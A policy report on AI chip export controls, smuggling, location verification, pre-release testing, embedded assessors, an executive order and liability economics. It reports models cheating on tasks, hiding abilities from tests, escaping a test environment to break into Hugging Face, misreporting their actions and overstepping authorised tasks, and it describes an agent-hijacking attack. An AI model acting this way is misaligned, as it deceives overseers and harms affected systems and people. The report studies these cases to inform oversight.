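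Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that by the autumn of 2026, a seller needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever the chips were going. Chinese firms that could not buy the chips still appeared to be allowed to rent time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to Chinese firms. BIS now maintains that such rental has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of those involved.

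The November 2026 rule on remote access limits a Chinese company to 12 million units of "total processing performance" from one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, training a model of Llama's size on 750 chips would take about four years, though the same chips could run dozens of copies of it. The limit therefore hinders training large models much more than running them. Because the rule counts data centres together only if they are linked, a company may also be able to exceed the limit by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

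BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the seller files reports. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November.

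The government had been opening one route while closing another. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. The terms would have been difficult to enforce anyway, because BIS has limited resources and no jurisdiction in China (*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia’s H200 chips*).

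### How many chips get through

All estimates of chip smuggling are indirect because smugglers do not publish records. The most thorough recent estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Including undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated with 90 per cent confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

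Two other kinds of evidence suggest that the trade is large, though neither measures it well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons too, so the gap is suggestive at most.

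Two cases show how the trade can work. Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. In November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to its Entity List of foreign firms that need special licences. Megaspeed was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

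Much less is known about rental. The anonymous *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. This gives the size of the market but not China's share of it. If, for illustration, that share were 10 per cent, Chinese companies would be renting 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The November rule might therefore matter more than any crackdown on smugglers, or it might matter little.

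Smuggling on this scale does not mean the controls failed. If about a third of China's compute was smuggled, its developers still had far fewer chips than American developers and presumably paid more for them. But the estimates show that a licence requirement alone does not keep chips out of a country.

### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is trying to tighten the controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to include three chip measures. The measures were not yet law, but Congress has passed the bill every year for half a century.

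The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe an updated text that makes it permanent. The version first introduced in the House instead gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. It directs American officials to negotiate with allies and then apply controls to foreign suppliers, who would also need permission to service restricted machines already in China.

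The Chip Security Act would address diversion by having the Commerce Department require a way to track or count advanced chips sent abroad. This need not involve new technology, since the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted on-site audits or a company's certificate as well as electronic checks.

### Checking where a chip is

The main electronic method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its reply, which contains a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shanghai, more than 3,600 kilometres apart, would take at least 24 milliseconds. A smuggler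 can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Making the chip seem closer would require something harder, such as extracting its secret key and replying from a machine near the server.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that existing chips would need only an update to their built-in software, and that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world. The location estimates are coarse. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites 20 miles at best.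 Either would usually be accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not always from one in Singapore.

Using such checks across an industry is a much bigger step than demonstrating them. Nvidia and other companies once objected that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, a tiny fraction of the millions in use. It relies on software that customers install on their servers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how auditors will check locations.

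The technique is thus ready for large trials, but nobody has shown that it works against determined smugglers. They could disconnect the chips, and officials would then know that something was wrong but not where the chips had gone. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that controls introduced too early could slow chips down or make foreign buyers distrust American products. A location check also cannot identify the user, so it would not detect a company in Beijing using a chip that is in the correct Malaysian data centre.

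### How denial can weaken the trigger

There is suggestive but weak evidence that chip controls weaken compute thresholds by pushing developers to train more efficiently. DeepSeek's models fit the pattern, but American developers, who face no such controls, also economise on compute. Chinese developers also kept some access to chips through smuggling and rental. Ansari cites an argument that efficient open-weight models have made controls on chip supply partly obsolete, but this does not show that the controls caused the efficiency. A convincing test would measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed set of abilities fell before and after October 2022, comparing developers that lost access to chips with developers that kept it.

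Uncertainty about whether export controls lead rivals to manage with fewer chips matters more to an export office than to a regulator who sets a compute threshold. The regulator has to expect efficiency to improve whatever the cause, so it needs to review the threshold regularly and have a way to cover models below it.

Denying compute could also make the compute trigger less reliable by giving developers a reason to lie. A company that trained a model on smuggled chips cannot report its compute accurately without risking questions about where the chips came from. It may understate the figure or decline to sell in places that ask for one. This is an inference from incentives, not a documented pattern, but if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, many Chinese training runs may have used smuggled chips.

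In other respects, export controls can make a compute threshold easier to enforce. To satisfy the November rule, exporters must identify a foreign data centre's customers and their owners, and according to National Law Review, BIS expects them to keep records of these checks. A safety regulator could use the same records to spot a large training run that nobody had reported. The regulator would first have to get them from an export office that collected them for another purpose, and they would be of little help in spotting runs on China's own chips.

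## From test results to release decisions

A compute threshold can identify models that deserve scrutiny, but someone still has to decide what to look for and how to act on the results. In the United States, developers make most of these decisions. Outsiders gained a larger role in 2026 through assessors who work inside the companies and a voluntary federal review.

### The steps and who takes them

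The path from a test to a release has seven steps.

| Step | Who usually acts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a danger | The developer, using legal definitions where they exist | Nobody tests for the danger that matters |
| Build a test | The developer, outside evaluators or a government body | The task is a poor stand-in for the danger |
| Set a threshold in advance | The developer or, for the federal review, the National Security Agency (NSA) | The threshold is vague enough to reinterpret later |
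| Run the test | The developer, sometimes with outsiders | The model cheats or hides what it can do |
| Judge the safeguards | The developer and the people it invites to attack them | Real attackers try harder than invited ones |
| Decide on release | The developer's managers and board | Commercial pressure outweighs the result |
| Monitor afterwards | The developer, if it hosts the model | Nobody can monitor copies of open weights |

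For the most part, companies choose which dangers their published safety frameworks cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Laws narrow the companies' choice. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act, mainly for models that people outside the company can use.

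OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a real example of the next steps. A danger such as "help with cyberattacks" is too broad to test directly, so experts gave the model specific targets. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to break out of the browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from these results that the model had crossed its Critical threshold. A company needs to set such a threshold before testing, because once it has an expensive finished model, it has a motive to find the result acceptable.

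Crossing the threshold did not settle the release decision, because a dangerous ability can be tolerable if the safeguards hold. OpenAI slowed development while it strengthened the safeguards, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing a model's abilities and testing its safeguards require different versions of the model. A tester measuring ability needs a copy that doesn't refuse, or the result will partly measure the refusals. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) received such a copy, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The result was still ambiguous, because the model's measured performance on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting a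 cheated task as a success makes the model look more capable than counting it as a failure. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since a model that cheats has shown some ability, though not the one the task was meant to measure.

Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before public release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at three stages: during research, before internal use, and before release. Models in research now train without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review the company's judgments, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Britain's AI Security Institute also says, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier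 AI development* (2026), that risks emerge earlier, during development.

### What a pass is worth

A model that passes a test is less likely to be dangerous, but how much less depends on how often the test catches dangerous models. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose developers build 1,000 models, and 100 of them have a dangerous ability. Before any testing, then, the chance that a given model is dangerous is 10 per cent. The test detects the ability in 80 per cent of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of those that don't. If d is the detection rate, the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is:

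P(dangerous, given a pass) = 0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.9]

Suppose some models can tell when they are being tested and hide their capabilities, which cuts the detection rate to 30 per cent. Releasing any model brings a benefit of 1, and releasing a dangerous one also causes harm of 30.

| | Detection at 80% | Detection at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass (of 100) | 20 | 70 |
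| Harmless models that pass (of 900) | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Average value of releasing it | 1 − 0.72 = +0.28 | 1 − 2.39 = −1.39 |

Release is worthwhile on average if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 30, or 3.3 per cent. A pass therefore justifies release in one case and not in the other, although the developer sees the same result in both. Much less effective concealment would also reverse the decision, because release stops being worthwhile once the tests detect fewer than about 72 per cent of dangerous models.

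A developer could respond by adding tests. If each test detects 80 per cent of dangerous models, a model that passes two independent tests has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If each detects 30 per cent, it would take five independent tests to get that chance below 3.3 per cent, and together they would hold back 41 per cent of harmless models. The tests may also not be independent. A model that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise others like it, so the tests would fail together. Similarly, the second instrument in Brainard's model adds nothing when it always fails along with the first.

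With the weak test, release becomes worthwhile once safeguards prevent about 58 per cent of the harm a dangerous model would do. If testers have demonstrated the danger, as they did with GPT-6 Astra, safeguards have to prevent about 97 per cent. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on safeguards to meet either threshold, because users can remove them.

If the harm in this example were 300 instead of 30, the test would have to detect more than 97 per cent of dangerous models before a pass could justify release without safeguards. But nobody knows the detection rate for a real model. Testers can estimate it by training a copy of the model to hide an ability they know it has and counting how often the test exposes it, but a model that learned to hide its abilities in some other way may be harder to catch. A report that a model "passed" is therefore of little use without an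 estimate of how often the test misses dangerous models.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

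The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, and the two changes may be related. Customers want an agent that pushes through obstacles, but some obstacles are limits the user set on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that the right balance is hard to find.

OpenAI released a model with critical hacking abilities after strengthening its protections against harmful hacking, whether caused by a user or the model itself, but held back a later model that overstepped its instructions. The released model's protections included monitoring everything it did and its written reasoning. A model that misreports its own actions is harder to make safe in that way, because monitoring depends partly on what the model discloses. OpenAI says alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend, matters more once a model has wide access, since the isolation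 that contains it during training no longer applies.

The decision is good evidence that a test result can stop a planned release, but weaker evidence that the process is reliable, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Jain told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but an outsider can't tell from that where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under unusual scrutiny. To judge the process, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treats a similar result when it is under less scrutiny, and whether it ever releases a model that has missed the same standard.

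### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have long tested models through an external interface, usually shortly before release and on the developer's terms. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that this arrangement misses risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally. It recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

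Anthropic was the first of the two companies to put a version of this into practice. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. It has kept tighter control over other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

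OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. The table compares the terms of the three arrangements for which most is known.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
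| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; free discussion only with approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |

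METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all tell the public something about what they had to leave out. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe its own limits as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to list which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. These rights matter because readers who don't know that a report has omissions may mistake it for a clean result instead of discounting it.

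Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over the sort of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

The other two arrangements at OpenAI have narrower purposes. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR had proposed a broader survey and asked to examine internal incidents. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

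Critics compared these arrangements with a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

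OpenAI's answer is partly reasonable, because a six-week pilot is a sensible way to find out what an assessor needs. But the terms still fall short of the pledge, and on an awkward point. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor might establish that a test is sound and still not learn whether managers acted on the result. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would come closer to that question by including information on how test results inform release decisions.

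More immediately, embedded assessors can improve the detection rate. Someone who can read a model's training records and reasoning may notice concealment that no outside test would reveal. Two of Apollo's four questions are whether training encourages a model to undermine its overseers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. In the illustrative example, raising detection from 30 to 80 per cent helped more than any likely change to the rest of the process.

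None of these assessors can stop a release. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Alarming results can therefore reach people with authority, but those people all belong to the organisation that wants to sell the model. The companies also choose their assessors, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure, but it would still need OpenAI's agreement to run another pilot.

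### Government testing by agreement

Government testers are more independent of the companies than invited assessors are, but in the United States they too need the developer's consent. The American testing body, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until its recent renaming, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

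Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The announcement describes the outcome as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with CAISI's findings can release the model anyway.

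Such testing has found serious problems. In July 2025 a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. The team found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so users were already exposed. OpenAI could still repair the product because it ran on the company's servers.

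The case suggests that voluntary testing works well when the developer and the government want the same thing. Here, both wanted to prevent strangers from taking over customers' accounts. The case provides much less evidence about what happens when a finding would delay a profitable release by months.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a more formal role in deciding who gets early access to the strongest models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no unusual hacking skill would fall outside its review.

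The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other security and science officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, helps shape the overall process, but the NSA does not have to consult it about a designation.

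Developers can then voluntarily work with the government in three ways. They can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and public release comes later still. They are meant to give defenders a head start. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it encourages access to covered models for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

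The order uses a test of ability, rather than compute, to decide which models to cover. Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of threshold promising but not yet practical. The administration has dealt with experts' disagreement about which tests to trust by letting one official decide. A test of ability will catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, if its developer submits it.

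The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. CBS News reported in September that the government still had not published its terms, so outsiders do not know, among other important things, how it will treat open-weight models. The order does not distinguish between open and hosted models, but its process depends on a developer being able to release a model to a few partners and withhold it from everyone else. A developer can do this with an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights. If the framework excludes such models, the government will not review the releases that nobody can reverse. There might be practical reasons to exclude them, since many developers of open models are Chinese and would be unlikely to hand a model to the NSA. Those reasons do not apply to an American developer about to publish the weights of a strong model, and that is the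 case in which 30 days of preparation would help defenders most.

### Whether the review amounts to a licence

The order does not create a licence, in the sense of permission without which an activity is illegal. It contains no penalty for a developer that does not take part, no power to refuse a release and no way to extend the 30 days. Section 3(c) also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for new models.

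The argument that the scheme amounts to licensing anyway rests on the order's wider context. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but stresses how much it sets up, including the classified benchmark and the review period. A developer that declines to take part will still need the government's goodwill to win contracts, obtain export licences and perhaps gain support against state laws. The administration has also shown that it can act by other means. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and an export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. Section 3(c) does not prevent either, because it restricts only how officials may interpret section 3, not their powers under other laws.

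The order therefore does not create a licensing system, but it could operate like one. An applicant who is refused a licence normally gets reasons and can appeal. A company that yields to informal pressure gets neither, and the order explicitly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer might in some respects be better off under a licensing law, which would have to state the grounds for refusal. Such a law would also be slower to change, and could keep small firms out of the market if it covered too many models.

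The best evidence would be a case in which a developer refused the review, or released a model over the government's objections, and the public could see what followed. If nothing happened, the scheme would look voluntary in practice as well as on paper. A delayed export licence or a cancelled contract would suggest that it was not.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score means less scrutiny. Questions that appear online can also end up in training data by accident. In the earlier example, publishing the test might reduce the share of dangerous models it detects from 80 per cent to 30 per cent. Publishing a cyber benchmark can also expose weaknesses in systems that people still use, because realistic tasks may describe them.

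But a secret test might have a detection rate of 30 per cent without anyone outside the government knowing. Outsiders learned of METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol because METR explained that its result depended on how it handled cheating. The NSA will face similar choices in scoring its own benchmark. If it makes a poor one, a dangerous model could escape designation or a harmless one could be put through the review, and few people would be able to object. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the officials whose work would be checked decide how much outside checking takes place.

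These arguments justify hiding the test's contents much more than the framework's rules. Learning how the government chooses trusted partners, what happens after a designation or whether open-weight models are covered wouldn't help a developer cheat on a hacking test. But rivals and customers have good reason to want to know these rules. Trusted partner status gives a security firm early use of a tool that its competitors lack, and the public can't tell whether officials chose the firm for its competence or its connections.

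The government could keep the questions classified and still publish the rules, the number of models it has designated and how long each review took. It could also let cleared experts from outside the NSA check the benchmark and publish an estimate of its error rates. OpenAI's voluntary pilot already works somewhat like this. Transluce will publish the conditions it worked under, and the full findings will go to a committee in confidence. A federal programme's public terms should be at least as clear as those of a private company's pilot.

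## Liability alongside safety rules

Courts can make a developer pay for the harm a release causes, while the federal review and the assessors inside AI companies cannot. Legislators therefore have to decide whether a given risk calls for liability, safety rules or both.

### Four tests for choosing between them

The usual starting point is the work of the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

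Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability, because a developer knows its own model and what each safeguard costs, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. A regulator that can't see the differences between firms has to set one standard for all of them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that a single standard demands too much of the safer firms and too little of the more dangerous ones. But regulators sometimes know things that developers don't. Intelligence agencies, for example, may know which attackers are trying to use AI and what they want to attack. If companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, they will take too little care under liability alone.

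The second test is whether the injurer can pay. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount. Lawyers call this being "judgment-proof", and Shavell (1986) analysed it in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A frontier developer could probably compensate a hospital for a week of disrupted computers, but perhaps not a country for a month without electricity.

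Someone must also bring a claim. Parents may know that their son talked to ChatGPT, but the victim of a fraudulent email may never learn whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if only one injurer in four ends up paying, courts could in theory restore the incentive to take care by awarding four times the harm. But a firm runs out of money sooner when awards are larger. Victims who do sue often lack evidence. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), many AI cases end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are in proprietary models, logs and databases. Developers can demand that claimants justify their requests for material that only the developers have seen.

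Liability costs little until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect even firms that never do any harm. But claims are expensive once they begin. Shavell reports estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that victims receive. Supervising frontier developers also need not cost much, because there are few of them.

Together, the tests favour liability for harms that are fairly common, traceable and small enough for the responsible party to pay for, and rules for catastrophes. Shavell similarly concluded that, in older industries, serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation.

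### A safeguard worth buying that the developer declines

A worked example shows how much difference the ability to pay can make. All its numbers are illustrative. A safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Society gains 0.1 per cent of $100 billion, or $100 million, so the safeguard is worth twice its price. The developer owns $20 billion. In Shavell's model, what it saves is:

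saving = fall in probability × chance of a successful suit × the smaller of the harm and its assets

Even if a successful suit is certain, the developer saves only 0.1 per cent of $20 billion, or $20 million, so it declines to spend $50 million. It would spend that much only if it owned more than $50 billion.

Limited assets distort release decisions too. Shavell (2005) notes that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause will engage in risky activities too often. Suppose the developer installs the safeguard anyway and would then earn $60 million from releasing the model, and no one else would benefit. The expected harm is still $100 million, so society would be better off without the release. But the developer expects to pay only $20 million, so it releases the model.

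Legislators could respond in several ways. The table shows how some of them change the developer's decision about the safeguard.

| Arrangement | What the developer saves by installing it | Does it install it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $20 million | No |
| Liability plus a $1 million fine for going without | $21 million | No |
| Insurance for the full $100 billion, priced by risk | $100 million | Yes |
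| Insurance for the full $100 billion, at a flat price | Nothing | No |
| Insurance for the first $25 billion, priced by risk | $45 million | No |
| Punitive damages of $8 billion, with ten near misses per catastrophe | $100 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages of $20 billion, with one near miss per catastrophe | $40 million | No |

A rule can get the developer to adopt the safeguard if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can seek under SB 53, would be far too small here. The fine would have to exceed $30 million, or the regulator would need the power to block the release. The regulator must also know that the safeguard exists and works, and how large the risk is. If it imposed the same rule on a model with a tenth of the risk, the developer would spend $50 million to save society $10 million.

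Compulsory insurance can encourage care through the premium. An insurer that knew the odds would charge about $200 million to cover the accident without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the developer would install the safeguard. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard is in place, it has to charge the same either way. Installing it then saves the developer nothing, and the developer has less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. This tendency of insured people to take less care is called moral hazard. Insurers may also be unable to offer enough cover. If a policy covers only the first $25 billion, installing the safeguard saves the developer $25 million in premiums and $20 million of its own expected losses, which is less than the safeguard costs.

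Punitive damages go beyond compensation. A court could award them after a near miss, a small accident that might easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, and the safeguard halves the chance of both. An extra $8 billion for each near miss would make up for the $80 billion that the developer could never pay after a catastrophe. If near misses are no more common than catastrophes, even taking everything the developer owns would not be enough. Punitive damages also fail if the safeguard prevents catastrophes but not near misses, because installing it would not reduce the awards.

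### How an uncertain standard can make rules and liability complements

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a reason to combine rules with liability even when firms can pay for all the harm they cause. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, and a firm facing a new technology can't be sure how much care a court will require. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in the working-paper version, gave genetic engineering as an example.

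A firm that is unsure what standard of care a court will apply has an incentive to take too little care, because it might escape liability anyway. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance that a court finds it negligent, which can lead it to take too much. The incentive to take too much care is stronger when the firm has a fairly good idea of the standard. When the firm is very unsure, the incentive to take too little is stronger, and a minimum safety rule can then help.

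In another illustrative example, a court might require a developer to have spent $20 million on safety (a 50 per cent chance), $60 million (30 per cent) or $160 million (20 per cent). The average is $60 million, which is also the best level of spending for society.

| Spending on safety | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, no rule | Developer's expected cost, $30 million minimum |
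|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $90 million | $110 million | $65 million | Not allowed |
| $30 million | $77 million | $107 million | $68.5 million | $107 million |
| $60 million | $45 million | $105 million | $69 million | $78 million |
| $160 million | $20 million | $180 million | $160 million | $160 million |

Without a rule, the developer spends $20 million and hopes for a lenient court. Suppose a regulator then requires it to spend at least $30 million. The developer now expects every court to demand more than $20 million, so the chances of the two higher standards rise to 60 and 40 per cent. Spending only $30 million would leave it liable for any accident, and its cheapest choice becomes $60 million. This is the right level of care, and twice what the rule requires. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that, when a rule supplements negligence liability in this way, the regulator should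 generally set it below the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument, which needs a mild further assumption.

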